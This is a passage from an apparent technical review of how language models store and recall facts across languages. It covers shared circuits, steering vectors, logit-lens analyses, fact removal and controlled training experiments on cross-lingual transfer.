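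Two circuits can also overlap because both use components that the model needs for almost any text. *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) selected neurons for facts in each language and kept the ones that appeared in every set. This selection could include neurons that respond to most sentences. *Language Representation Projection* (2023) found that in mBERT, the neurons for Chinese and English facts overlapped considerably more when the facts had the same relation than when they had different ones. General-purpose neurons can't explain that difference, but neurons that respond to the relation rather than the specific fact can. A stricter test would check whether the overlap is greater when the prompts in both languages are about the capital of France than when one is about the capital of Japan.

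The shared attention heads are weaker evidence than the shared neurons, because models also share heads across languages for tasks that involve no facts. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how models match verbs to their subjects in 29 languages and found partly shared circuits, especially among languages that mark this agreement. The same head can also function differently in different languages. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studied sentences in which the model must identify who receives an object. The components were largely the same across languages, but some of the signals passing through them were specific to a language.

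Shared script does not seem to explain all the overlap in neurons between languages. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that when models processed facts, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers. But *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) found more overlap between some pairs of languages, such as Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters. The "Washington" neuron promotes the name in both Latin letters and Chinese characters, so it represents more than a spelling.

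Shared names are harder to rule out as an explanation in XICI. If a model recognizes Tobias Meister's name only in Latin letters, an expert for that spelling would be prominent in German and Indonesian but not in Japanese. Subtracting each language's average would not remove this expert, because few other questions mention Meister. Blocking it would erase the answer in both German and Indonesian, even if it only detected the name and stored no fact about him.

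Counting shared components is also a crude way to compare circuits. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten English tasks in five models. Five tasks tested grammar and word knowledge, and the others included recalling capitals. For two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$, each a set of connections between components, they calculated

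$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. The median was 0.11 between the two kinds of task, and only 0.15 among the grammar and word tasks themselves. By this measure, the models have no unified language circuit that stands apart from their knowledge. But when Hanna and colleagues used the circuit for one task to perform another, the grammar and word circuits did better on each other's tasks than on the rest. Circuits can therefore do similar work with few connections in common.

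They also warn against setting neurons to zero, as Liu and colleagues did. Neurons are rarely at zero in normal use, so the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the lost information. A few neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and disturbing them can harm almost everything the model does. A control group of randomly chosen neurons would seldom include them.

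Even if a model used different components to recall a fact in English and in Korean, that wouldn't prove that language is the reason. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) found that different tasks can rely on different parameters for the same fact. During training, a model that had learned a fact for one task often failed to use it in another. Some apparent language barriers may therefore come from differences in how the question is asked.

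Experiments that make a model forget facts avoid some of these problems because they change the weights and then test the model in several languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that forgetting spread unevenly to languages the training had not targeted. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) separated the weight changes associated with a set of facts into a part common to all languages and a remainder for each language. Removing the common part caused forgetting in every language, while removing one language's remainder affected mainly that language. These results fit a partly shared store of facts better than a single language-neutral store or a separate store for each language.

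### Removing facts without losing fluency

Facts might also be separable from fluency in any language. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing parts of the weights that few texts depend on. The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts text, and its curvature in a given direction measures how sharply it rises as the weights move that way. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high in directions that many texts depend on and low in those that matter to only a few.

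To apply this to a weight matrix $W$, they wrote it as a sum of simple matrices:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

The vectors $v_j$ are the main directions of the inputs to $W$, and $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the inputs lie along each one. The vectors $u_i$ and the values $\lambda_i$ describe the gradients at the output in the same way. These gradients indicate how the loss would respond to small changes in the output. In three late layers of OLMo 2 7B, the team kept the highest-curvature terms, up to 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest.

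After the edit, the model could recite only 3.4 percent of a set of memorized passages word for word, down from almost all of them. It kept 74 to 86 percent of its original accuracy on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and 93 to 99 percent when the prompt contained the relevant text. Logical reasoning barely changed, but arithmetic declined more than factual recall. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting text.

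Verbatim passages were therefore much easier to remove than facts. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 percent for companies' chief executives but hardly changed for countries' largest cities. Merullo and colleagues suggest that recall uses specialized directions in the weights, but the results for common facts indicate that some knowledge depends on directions that the model uses widely. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, also removed memorized text from Pythia models, by changing a small set of influential parameters.

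Another approach is to keep facts out of the weights from the start. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained models on English text in which placeholders such as "PERSON184" replaced most names. In one test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3.9 percent of questions correctly from memory, compared with 34.7 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same text with the names left in. When the prompt supplied the relevant text, the placeholder model scored higher, at 48.5 percent to 43.2. Recall fell partly because the test questions also had placeholders for names, and a model can't name a country's capital without knowing which country is meant. More usefully, the experiment shows that a model can learn to read and use language without learning many facts about named people and places.

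In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) stored many facts in an external database rather than in the model itself. They didn't penalize the model during training for failing to predict facts it could look up, so training put less pressure on it to memorize them. The resulting models performed competitively with much larger ones on standard tests. The researchers built in this separation deliberately, though, and ordinary training gives a model no such database.

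## Whether wrong answers come from missing knowledge or failed access

A model may correctly answer "Buddhism" to an English question about the main religion of Thailand, but get the same question wrong in Japanese. Three kinds of failure could cause this:

- A *storage failure* means that the fact isn't in the weights, or that the model stored it only for English.
- An *access failure* means that the fact is there, but the Japanese question doesn't retrieve it.
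- An *expression failure* means that the model retrieves the fact but doesn't manage to put it into Japanese.

On the shared-store view, a model that knows the answer in English has the fact for every language, so its Japanese error must be a failure to access or express it. The same is true on the pivot view, where the model recalls in English and then translates, but there an expression failure should also show "Buddhism" in the model's intermediate computation before the wrong Japanese answer. On the language-by-language view, many of these errors occur because the fact isn't stored for Japanese. The right answer should then not appear anywhere in the Japanese run, and a general push towards recalling facts shouldn't produce it, unless the push leads the model to its English entries.

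### Stored but out of reach

Even within one language, models fail to recall many facts that they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the text of an article up to the point where the answer appears. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two of them in the reverse direction. One question might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and its reverse which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If $g(q)$ is the share of right answers over repeated attempts at question $q$, then

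$$\text{stored: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in E, \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all } q \in Q$$

where $E$ contains the two storage tasks and $Q$ the four recall questions.

By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. The definitions create part of the gap between storage and recall, since a model has to pass only one storage task but all four recall questions. The reverse questions are better evidence of an access failure, because models answered them less well than the direct ones but did equally well on both when picking the right answer from a list.

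The study doesn't compare languages, but it shows why a wrong answer in Japanese is weak evidence that a fact is missing.

### A right answer inside a wrong one

In *Paths Not Taken*, a team from Brown University and the University of Tübingen looked for where multilingual recall breaks down. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, a 28-layer model, in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The questions covered ten relations and 477 facts, such as the official language of Canada, the colour of bananas and the university Haruki Murakami attended.

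The team used the logit lens to read the top word at the last token after each layer. When the model answered a Japanese question correctly, the English answer began to rise around layer 10 and ranked highest on average at layer 21. The Japanese answer overtook it only in the last few layers.

They then checked whether the right English answer ranked first at layer 21 for each question. Out of 1,000 questions in the five languages other than English, the model got about 213 right. It got 171 wrong even though the right English answer ranked first at that layer, and 616 wrong when it did not. The 171 look like failures of expression, and the 616 look like failures of access or storage.

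The split depends on which layer the team inspected. The table gives the numbers per 1,000 questions.

| Layer | Right, with the English answer inside | Right, without it | Wrong, with the English answer inside | Wrong, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 117 | 96 | 94 | 693 |
| 21 | 161 | 52 | 171 | 616 |
| 24 | 162 | 51 | 183 | 604 |
| 26 | 117 | 96 | 401 | 386 |
| 27 | 117 | 96 | 341 | 446 |

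Apparent expression failures therefore make up between an eighth and half of all errors. The top token counts as a match if it is any part of the English answer, so even short fragments can pass, which may explain some of the jump at layer 26. At layer 21, the English word wasn't the top token for about a quarter of the right answers, so either the model doesn't always pass through English or the lens misses it.

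The group of 616 is harder to interpret. On the test portion of the data, the model got 39 percent of the English questions wrong too, so it may not have stored some of these facts. Faulty prompts may also have caused some errors. The Japanese and Korean versions of "Elephant is biologically classified as a" are complete sentences, meaning roughly "Elephants are biologically classified", which leaves no natural place for "mammal". The Korean prompt about the original language of the *Iliad* names the Greek language instead of the poem.

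### Two vectors that restore some answers

The team first tried to repair the expression failures. When asked to translate an answer, such as "mammal" into the Spanish "mamífero", Llama succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the factual questions. In both tasks, the MLP parts of layers 22 to 27 did most of the conversion from English to the other language. But their activations in the two tasks had an average cosine similarity of only 0.5, which suggested that the model doesn't fully use its ability to translate when it answers factual questions.

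To engage it, the team calculated a *translation difference vector*. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over a set $T$ of translation prompts, did the same for a set $C$ of factual prompts, and subtracted:

$$\Delta^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{p \in T} h_p^{\ell} - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p \in C} h_p^{\ell}$$

Here $h_p^{\ell}$ is the vector for prompt $p$ at layer $\ell$. Both sets involve the same answers and languages, so these should largely cancel out, leaving whatever distinguishes a translation request from a factual question.

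The team added this vector at layer 21 and measured the *conversion rate*, the share of questions the model answered correctly among those where the right English answer appeared inside the model. It rose from 39.6 to 67.7 percent. This average gives the five non-English languages equal weight, and Chinese, where the rate rose from 0 to 67 percent, contributed much of the gain. The starting rate is higher, at 49.5 percent, when the questions are pooled, because most of the right English answers appeared in French and Spanish runs, where the conversion rate was already higher. The gain remained when the team left out answers spelled the same in both languages.

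A second vector, the *recall vector*, was meant to fix failed access. At layer 16, the lens showed a word for the relation, such as "religion", in 43 percent of English prompts but 33 percent of non-English prompts. The team wrote prompts with five worked examples, such as a list of countries and their religions, before the question. They averaged the residual stream at the last token of these prompts over all relations and languages, then added twice this average at layer 3 to prompts without examples. In the five non-English languages, the share of questions with the right English answer at layer 21 rose from 29 to 52 percent.

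The next table shows the percentage of test questions that the model answered correctly.

| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| The five together | 20.1 | 31.5 | 39.4 | 41.2 |
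| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

The team reports an average gain of 19 points from using both vectors across all evaluated languages. As a group, the five non-English languages gained 21 points, while English gained 2. The recall vector alone raised English accuracy by 11 points, so some of the errors it corrects aren't specific to other languages.

Another experiment suggests how the recall vector works. For each relation, the team switched off the five attention heads that mattered most for English questions. This damaged correct answers in the other languages but had almost no effect on runs that had failed to find the English answer, suggesting those runs hadn't been using the heads. After the team added the recall vector, switching off the heads damaged these runs too. This fits Sun and colleagues' claim that attention heads sometimes fail to reach a fact the model shares across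 languages.

Putting five worked examples in the prompt did better than the vectors, and fine-tuning also reached higher overall accuracy. The two vectors together did better than having the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back, because errors accumulate over those three steps. In one case, the model turned a Chinese question about the original language of the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* into one about the cathedral, and answered "Latin". Most of the analysis concerns one small model, although using both vectors also helped Qwen2.5 3B in most languages.

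### What a successful repair proves

Suppose the recall vector changes a wrong Japanese answer about Thailand's main religion into the Japanese word for Buddhism. The vector is an average over ten relations and several languages, so it can hardly contain the fact that Thailand is mainly Buddhist. That fact must already have been in the model's weights, so the original error was a failure to access or express it.

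This argument works only if the repair doesn't supply the answer. Patching in a vector from a successful run, as Qian and Scherrer did, can also insert the fact itself. A vector averaged over many unrelated facts is much less likely to do so.

The model might also have guessed. Several of the ten relations have only a few likely answers, and the team noticed that the lens sometimes showed nonsense such as "WHAT" before the translation vector and a meaningful word such as "mammals" after it. If the vector only made the model name some class of animal, the model could get elephants right without recalling anything. To rule this out, we could compare the repaired model with one that always gives the most common answer for each relation. Repairs are more convincing for relations with many possible answers, such as the university a person attended.

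A failed repair proves much less, because the vector may be too weak, act at the wrong layer or address the wrong fault. The worked examples gave higher accuracy than the vectors, so they must have brought out some right answers that the vectors missed. Unless those were all lucky guesses, the model had stored facts that the vectors failed to reach. Repairs can therefore set a minimum on how many facts a model has stored, but they can't show that it lacks the rest.

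Even a successful repair doesn't show that Japanese and English share a store of facts. In the imaginary model with two tables of facts, the recall vector might produce the right answer to a Japanese question either by retrieving the entry from the Japanese table or by sending the question to the English table.

### Errors in the last layers

*Lost in Multilinguality* points more strongly to failures of expression. The researchers compiled KLAR, a dataset of 2,619 facts from 20 relations in 17 languages. Each prompt is a question followed by "The answer is:", so the answer comes last in every language. They tested Llama 2 7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM 560M in seven. BLOOM's training text was 31 percent English.

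They judged complete answers instead of first tokens, which avoids counting some wrong answers as correct. In Chinese, for example, the names for South America and Antarctica begin with the same character. When BLOOM placed Vinson Massif in South America instead of Antarctica, a first-token test would have counted the answer as correct.

The team divided recall into stages by comparing the last-token vectors for pairs of prompts in different languages. Some pairs concerned the same fact, some had the same relation but different objects, and some had different relations. In Llama 2, the vectors for different relations began to diverge at about layer 9, and those for different objects at layer 12. Vectors for the same fact stayed similar until layer 28, where the model began to favour words in the output language.

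The team then examined questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. This excludes facts that the model doesn't know in any language, which *Paths Not Taken* had included. In the middle layers, the right answer rose in the ranking much as it did when the model answered correctly, and the wrong answer overtook it only in the last layers. For a Spanish question about the capital of the Netherlands, Llama 2 ranked "Amsterdam" first in earlier layers but answered "La Haya" (The Hague). For a Chinese question about the capital of West Germany, it ranked "Bonn" first but answered with the Chinese name for Berlin. The rankings are averages over many questions, so they don't show what share of the errors follow this pattern.

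These examples don't look like mistranslations, because a model that only had to translate "Amsterdam" into Spanish probably wouldn't produce "La Haya" (The Hague). The Hague is the seat of the Dutch government and Berlin is Germany's capital today, so both are plausible wrong answers to the original questions. Fierro and colleagues found that late MLP layers help extract the object, so these layers may also add associations. If the model learned those associations from Spanish or Chinese text, the errors would fit both the language-by-language view and a failure of expression.

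If the last layers introduce errors, skipping them should help. The team replaced them with a linear function of the vector $h_n$ at the last token:

$$f(h_n) = \beta W h_n + b$$

To find $W$ and $b$, the researchers took 25 correctly answered questions per relation, measured how the model's final vector responds to small changes in $h_n$, and averaged the results. $\beta$ corrects for this method's tendency to underestimate the response. Each language has its own function, used for all relations. The shortcut starts at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2 and at layer 21 of 24 in BLOOM.

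With the shortcut, average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 percent in Llama 2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 percent in BLOOM. The shortcut applies the same function to every fact in a language, so the information that identifies each recovered answer was probably already in $h_n$. But the shortcut also helped in English, where the model doesn't need to switch languages. English accuracy rose from 81.4 to 85.1 percent in Llama 2 and from 46.8 to 58.2 percent in BLOOM, which is more than BLOOM's average gain. Much of the improvement therefore comes from correcting late errors in general, rather than errors in switching languages. The team also tuned the shortcut for each language to maximize accuracy, which may have inflated the gains.

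Expression failures should be most common when the model knows the output language poorly. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) tests this on word translation from 3 source languages into 36 target languages. The right concept often appeared in the intermediate layers as a word in a widely used language, but the model failed to produce the word in a rarer target language. The researchers attribute a large proportion of poor output to such failures. Translation doesn't require the model to recall a fact, though, so the proportion may differ for factual questions.

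### Facts that lie close to a language

Some errors in other languages can be predicted from the English run alone. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. When two features with similar directions are active together, they interfere, and later layers may not recover both. To answer a Spanish question about the capital of Spain, a model must represent the fact and the Spanish language at the same time.

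The team took the vector $a$ for a fact from the English prompt, after subtracting the average for similar prompts. For each language, they ran 1,200 passages of ordinary text through the model and found a set of directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ that capture nearly all the variation in the resulting vectors. Because these directions are at right angles to one another, the team's measure of interference simplifies to

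$$\text{CI} = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lvert \cos(a, b_j) \rvert$$

It is zero if the fact's vector is at right angles to every direction in the language's set.

Lu and colleagues applied the interference measure to KLAR facts that the model could recall in English. In Llama 3.2 3B, facts with more interference were more often wrong in every other language tested. Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 14B gave similar results, except that the measure failed for Chinese in Qwen. They suggest that Qwen's training in both English and Chinese may let it represent facts directly in Chinese.

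The language-by-language view doesn't obviously predict this pattern. If Spanish answers came from a separate Spanish entry, the direction of the English vector shouldn't matter. But the evidence is only a correlation, and rarity could explain it, since a rare fact might have a poorly defined vector in English and also be missing from the Spanish training text. A stronger test would be to move a fact's vector away from the Spanish directions and check whether the answer improves.

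### Answers that appear on some attempts

A model that lacks a fact has to guess, and its guesses should have little to do with the right answer. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test for missing knowledge. One question is when the organization Kreeda Bharti began. The answer, 1992, comes from a Hindi Wikipedia article. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets it right in Hindi but often wrong in Hebrew. If the model couldn't use the fact in Hebrew at all, its answers there might be almost any year. If it were only less confident, they should scatter around 1992.

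In their model of the problem, the probabilities of the possible answers in the source and target languages are

$$p_{\text{source}} = \text{softmax}(\alpha_s z), \qquad p_{\text{target}} = \text{softmax}(\alpha_t z')$$

If the model only lacks confidence, $z'$ equals $z$ and $\alpha_t$ is smaller than $\alpha_s$, so the same answer remains the most probable but by a smaller margin. If the knowledge is unavailable, $z'$ favours a different answer. Combining several attempts should bring the answers in the two languages closer together only if the model lacks confidence.

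Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question in each language from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For about 90 percent of the ECLeKTic questions, the averaged answers in the source and target languages differed no more than correct answers in different wordings do. This suggests that most errors come from low confidence. However, the target average combined answers from 11 languages, so errors in different directions could cancel out. An educated guess can also be close to the correct answer. For example, a model that knows only that Kreeda Bharti is a modern Indian organization might guess dates scattered around the late twentieth century.

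Diskind and colleagues improved accuracy on ECLeKTic by having models reason in other languages, though those gains could come from facts that the model stored for only one language. The advantage was about as large on CLIKE, whose facts appear in the Wikipedia of every language tested. Letting the model consider a fact's origin and choose a language to reason in raised accuracy by 16 points, compared with 7 for reasoning in the question's own language.

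Trying many languages and choosing among the answers brought gains of about 18 points on CLIKE and 21 on ECLeKTic. At least one attempt was right far more often, by 31 and 44 points over the baseline, so the models often produced the right answer and then failed to select it. Diskind and colleagues caution that these upper limits may be optimistic, because more attempts also mean more chances to be lucky. Their results on CLIKE show how much repetition alone can do:

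| Method | Questions with at least one right answer (%) |
|---|---|
| one direct answer in the question's language | 54.8 |
| 13 attempts, reasoning in the question's language | 76.3 |
| attempts through 13 different languages | 86.9 |

About two thirds of the increase came from reasoning and trying again in the same language, and the rest came from changing languages. Some of these answers must be lucky guesses, but even in the language of the question, a model seems able to recall many of the facts that it misses on its first attempt.

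On ECLeKTic, having the model reason in the language of the source article gave 51.0 percent accuracy, while letting it work out the fact's origin and choose a language gave 53.1 percent. If the model could reach these facts only through the source language, the first method should have worked at least as well as the second. Thinking about where a person or place comes from may instead help the model identify the subject, whichever language it then reasons in.

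## Whether a fact learned in one language can be recalled in another

A model has shared storage if it can recall in Persian a fact that appeared only in English in its training data. Testing this requires knowing what the training data contained. If the model correctly answers in Persian that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, it may have carried the fact over from English text, learned it from Persian text, or guessed a place that suits a famous physicist.

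In an observational study, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed the model OLMo 7B through its training and tested it on 1,197 KLAR facts in 12 languages. OLMo's training text is public, so they could count the documents in which the subject and object of each fact appear together. The logarithm of that count predicted recall closely, with a correlation of 0.93. The model also correctly recalled some rare facts, including 238 in Korean that fell below the count that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The team attributes such cases mainly to transfer from English.

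However, many of these facts concerned relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent, where a guess often succeeds. Facts that were rare in the Korean text may also still have appeared there. For languages that share a script, the count doesn't show whether a document containing "France" and "Paris" is in English or French. Liu and colleagues say that identifying when transfer happens would require controlled changes to the training text.

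### Counting exposures to invented facts

Researchers can control how often a model sees a fact in each language by inventing the fact. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues invented 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic and inserted each fact a chosen number of times in each language. Each fact had 200 to 300 short paraphrases per language, written in forms such as advertisements and forum replies. The Arabic passages spelled the names in Arabic script, so the names had no tokens in common with the English ones. No document in the ordinary training text appeared in both languages.

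The team divided the facts into 16 groups, one for every combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in English with the same four numbers in Arabic. After training, they tested recall with four-choice questions and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B + \varepsilon$$

Here $\text{acc}_A$ is the accuracy on questions in language $A$, $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of exposures in the two languages, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_A$ is the accuracy gained per exposure in the language of the question, and $\beta_B$ is the gain per exposure in the other language. The transfer score is their ratio:

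$$\text{CL}_{\text{eq}} = 100 \times \frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}$$

A score of 100 means that an Arabic passage helps the model answer English questions as much as an English passage does, and a score of 0 means that it doesn't help at all.

In one model with 360 million parameters, $\beta_A$ for English questions was 0.000490 and $\beta_B$ was 0.00000312. A thousand English exposures therefore raised accuracy on these questions by 49 percentage points, while a thousand Arabic exposures raised it by 0.3 points. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is 0.64 percent. Averaging this ratio with the score for Arabic questions gives the first figure in this table.

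| Languages | Parameters | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9 |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9 |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the first score runs from −5.5 to 7.4, so the model may not have transferred anything. The larger model's score looks better, but Gaber and colleagues warn against reading much into differences of a few points.

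Arabic text did help with English in another way. A model trained only on the English half had a perplexity of 20.51 on English text. Adding the Arabic half lowered it to 19.53, and adding Russian instead lowered it to 18.99. The languages must share something useful for predicting text, perhaps grammar or how topics relate, but knowledge of particular facts hardly transferred. Evidence that a model shares grammatical features across languages, such as Brinkmann and colleagues found, therefore doesn't establish that it shares facts.

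The team also tried two common remedies. Replacing words in the training text with their translations gave a score of 2.2 at best, and rewarding the model for similar internal vectors on matching passages gave 2.5. However, *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) reports that swapping English words for translations during training improved performance on tasks in eight target languages. Both results can be right, because a model that gets better at Arabic generally will do better on Arabic tasks, but the ratio between the two coefficients needn't change if the model also learns more from each Arabic passage.

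### Two copies of English

Arabic and English differ in script, grammar and much else, and any of these differences might block transfer. To isolate one of them, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English. They doubled the vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so that token $t$ in the first copy became token $t + V$ in the second. The copies had identical grammar and meanings but shared no tokens, like English printed in two unrelated alphabets.

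The score was −2.6 percent at 360 million parameters and −1.5 percent at 7 billion, which the team reads as no transfer. It was −0.1 even when both copies contained the same documents apart from the invented facts. Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent transfer, even when grammar and culture are the same.

In the trained model, matching tokens, such as the two versions of "dog", had almost unrelated *embeddings* (the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first layer). Their similarity was 0.012, on a scale where 1 means identical. But the two sets of embeddings had a similar overall arrangement, and a single linear map could bring many of the matching tokens close together. The two sets resembled each other about as much as embeddings from two separately trained models did, so the model had in effect learned English twice. Two languages can therefore have similarly arranged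 vectors in a model that shares no facts between them.

The team then forced matching tokens to share part of their embeddings.

| Share of each embedding tied (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.6 |
| 20 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 82.7 |
| 90 | 95.8 |
| 99.9 | 99.0 |

Transfer rises steeply between 20 and 50 percent. The high scores also show that the test can detect transfer when it occurs. Transfer was also strong, with a score of 59.9, when the copies completely shared only their most frequent 2 percent of tokens, which make up half of all running text. When matching tokens started with identical embeddings, the score was 78.6, even though training then partly undid the match.

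Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found the same kind of separation with up to eight copies of English and models of up to about a billion parameters. They mainly measured how well the models predicted text. They also showed that the network itself is capable of sharing between copies. When they trained a model on one copy and then duplicated its embeddings for the others, it predicted every copy as well as the original after only a little more training. Ordinary training from a random start didn't produce this result.

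They also added passages followed by their translation into another copy. The models soon translated between copies almost perfectly, but with two copies this didn't improve their predictions of ordinary text, so the models were still learning each copy largely separately. This weakens the translation experiments by Dumas and colleagues as evidence about facts, because a model can evidently connect the words of two languages without pooling what it learns from them.

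### Arabic in English words

If separate tokens prevent a model from recalling in one language a fact it learned in another, giving two real languages the same tokens should help. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English word from a dictionary but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. The Arabic for "The disjoint languages failed to share knowledge" becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". The dictionary is reversible, so a program can turn the model's output back into Arabic.

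| Treatment of the second language | Arabic: score (%) | Russian: score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| original script | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| word-by-word translation | 12.6 | 23.3 |
| translation with a shuffled dictionary | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Latin spelling of the original words | −0.3 | not reported |

The last two rows show that shared tokens help only if they mean the same thing in both languages. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave the languages shared tokens, but facts did not transfer between them.

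Even with word-by-word translation, an Arabic passage was worth only about an eighth of an English one. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did no better, scoring 12.5. Tying half of each embedding had almost solved the problem for two copies of English, but it gave only 1.7 percent for Arabic in English words. The team suggests that flaws in the dictionary and the remaining differences between the languages explain the rest. Separate tokens can therefore cause a model to store facts separately, but removing that cause for real languages leaves most of the separation in place.

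The size of these scores also depends on the straight line. In fact, recall improves quickly over the first few hundred exposures and then levels off. Gaber and colleagues therefore tried a logarithmic curve as well:

$$\text{acc}_A = a \log(N_A + \rho N_B + 1) + b$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of English exposures that one Arabic exposure is worth. The curve fits better than the straight line, but it puts $\rho$ at only 0.0015 for ordinary Arabic and 0.0049 for Arabic in English words, so a thousand passages of the latter are worth about five English ones. The team prefers the straight line because the curve's parameters can compensate for one another, which makes $\rho$ hard to estimate. Both methods rank the main conditions in the same order, and that ranking is more reliable than the 12.6 percent figure. Each score also comes from a single training run.

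### Languages that merge or split

A much smaller experiment produced perfect transfer in some models. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), Blum, Filippova and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models with about 2 million parameters on pairs of artificial languages. Each language was a set of sentence templates made of random tokens, with gaps for a person and a city or year. For example, "Luke Dunn Montgom verstarb Diazs Foxs Blacks mundo 1949 1917" means that Luke Dunn was born in 1917. The two languages in a pair had different templates but used the same tokens for people, cities and years.

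The team stated between 0 and 30 percent of the facts in both languages and the rest in only one. All the models recalled more than 99 percent of facts in the language they had learned them in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

Blum and colleagues trace the difference to two properties of the training text. A language is *informative* if knowing it helps to predict the answer. For example, Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so "Madrid" is a better guess in Spanish. A language is *extractable* if it is easy to recognize, as Greek is from its alphabet. When both hold, a model can reduce its errors by telling the languages apart before it has learned any facts. Its representations then separate by language, and the facts it learns later are tied to one language or the other.

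The team varied informativeness by adding the same number of new facts to a dataset in two ways. One version evened out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages, and the other increased the imbalance. Transfer was consistently worst in the second version. Balancing improved transfer even when no fact appeared in both languages, so the benefit didn't come from translations.

One experiment used single characters as tokens to vary how easily a model could tell which language a text was in. In one version both languages were in lower case, and in another the templates of the second language were in capitals. The facts and sentences were otherwise the same, but transfer was better when case didn't reveal the language. Adding more templates also improved transfer, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

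To measure how far a model had merged its languages, the team defined a *unification score*:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X, Y)}{\text{sim}(X, X)}\right]$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the sets of vectors for one fact in the two languages. The numerator is the average cosine similarity between the sets, and the denominator is the average similarity between different wordings in the same language. If these are 0.6 and 0.8, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that changing the language alters the vector no more than rewording the sentence does.

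Across training runs, the score's correlation with accuracy in the other language was 0.97. The team also calculated the score from gradients, which indicate how each example would change the weights, and got a correlation of 0.94. The gradient version is more directly relevant to storage, because if the Spanish and English statements of a fact would change the weights in similar ways, a model that learns one should partly learn the other. Part of both correlations must come from the share of facts stated in both languages, since a larger share raises both the score and the accuracy.

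Early in training, models that later transferred poorly, but not those that transferred well, went through a phase in which sentences in the same language had more similar vectors than sentences with the same meaning. A low score near the start of training can therefore be a sign of poor transfer later, although an untrained model also scores about 1 because it doesn't yet distinguish the languages.

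Informativeness and extractability don't fully explain the results for two copies of English. When both copies contained the same documents, knowing which copy a document came from revealed nothing about its content, yet no facts transferred. In another run, Gaber and colleagues used the same tokens for both copies but scrambled which token stood for which word in the second, so a single token no longer identified the copy. The score was still −2.6 percent. The models of Blum and colleagues had a shared token for every person, city and year, which these models lacked. Making the language harder to identify may help only when the two languages already share something that has the same meaning in both.

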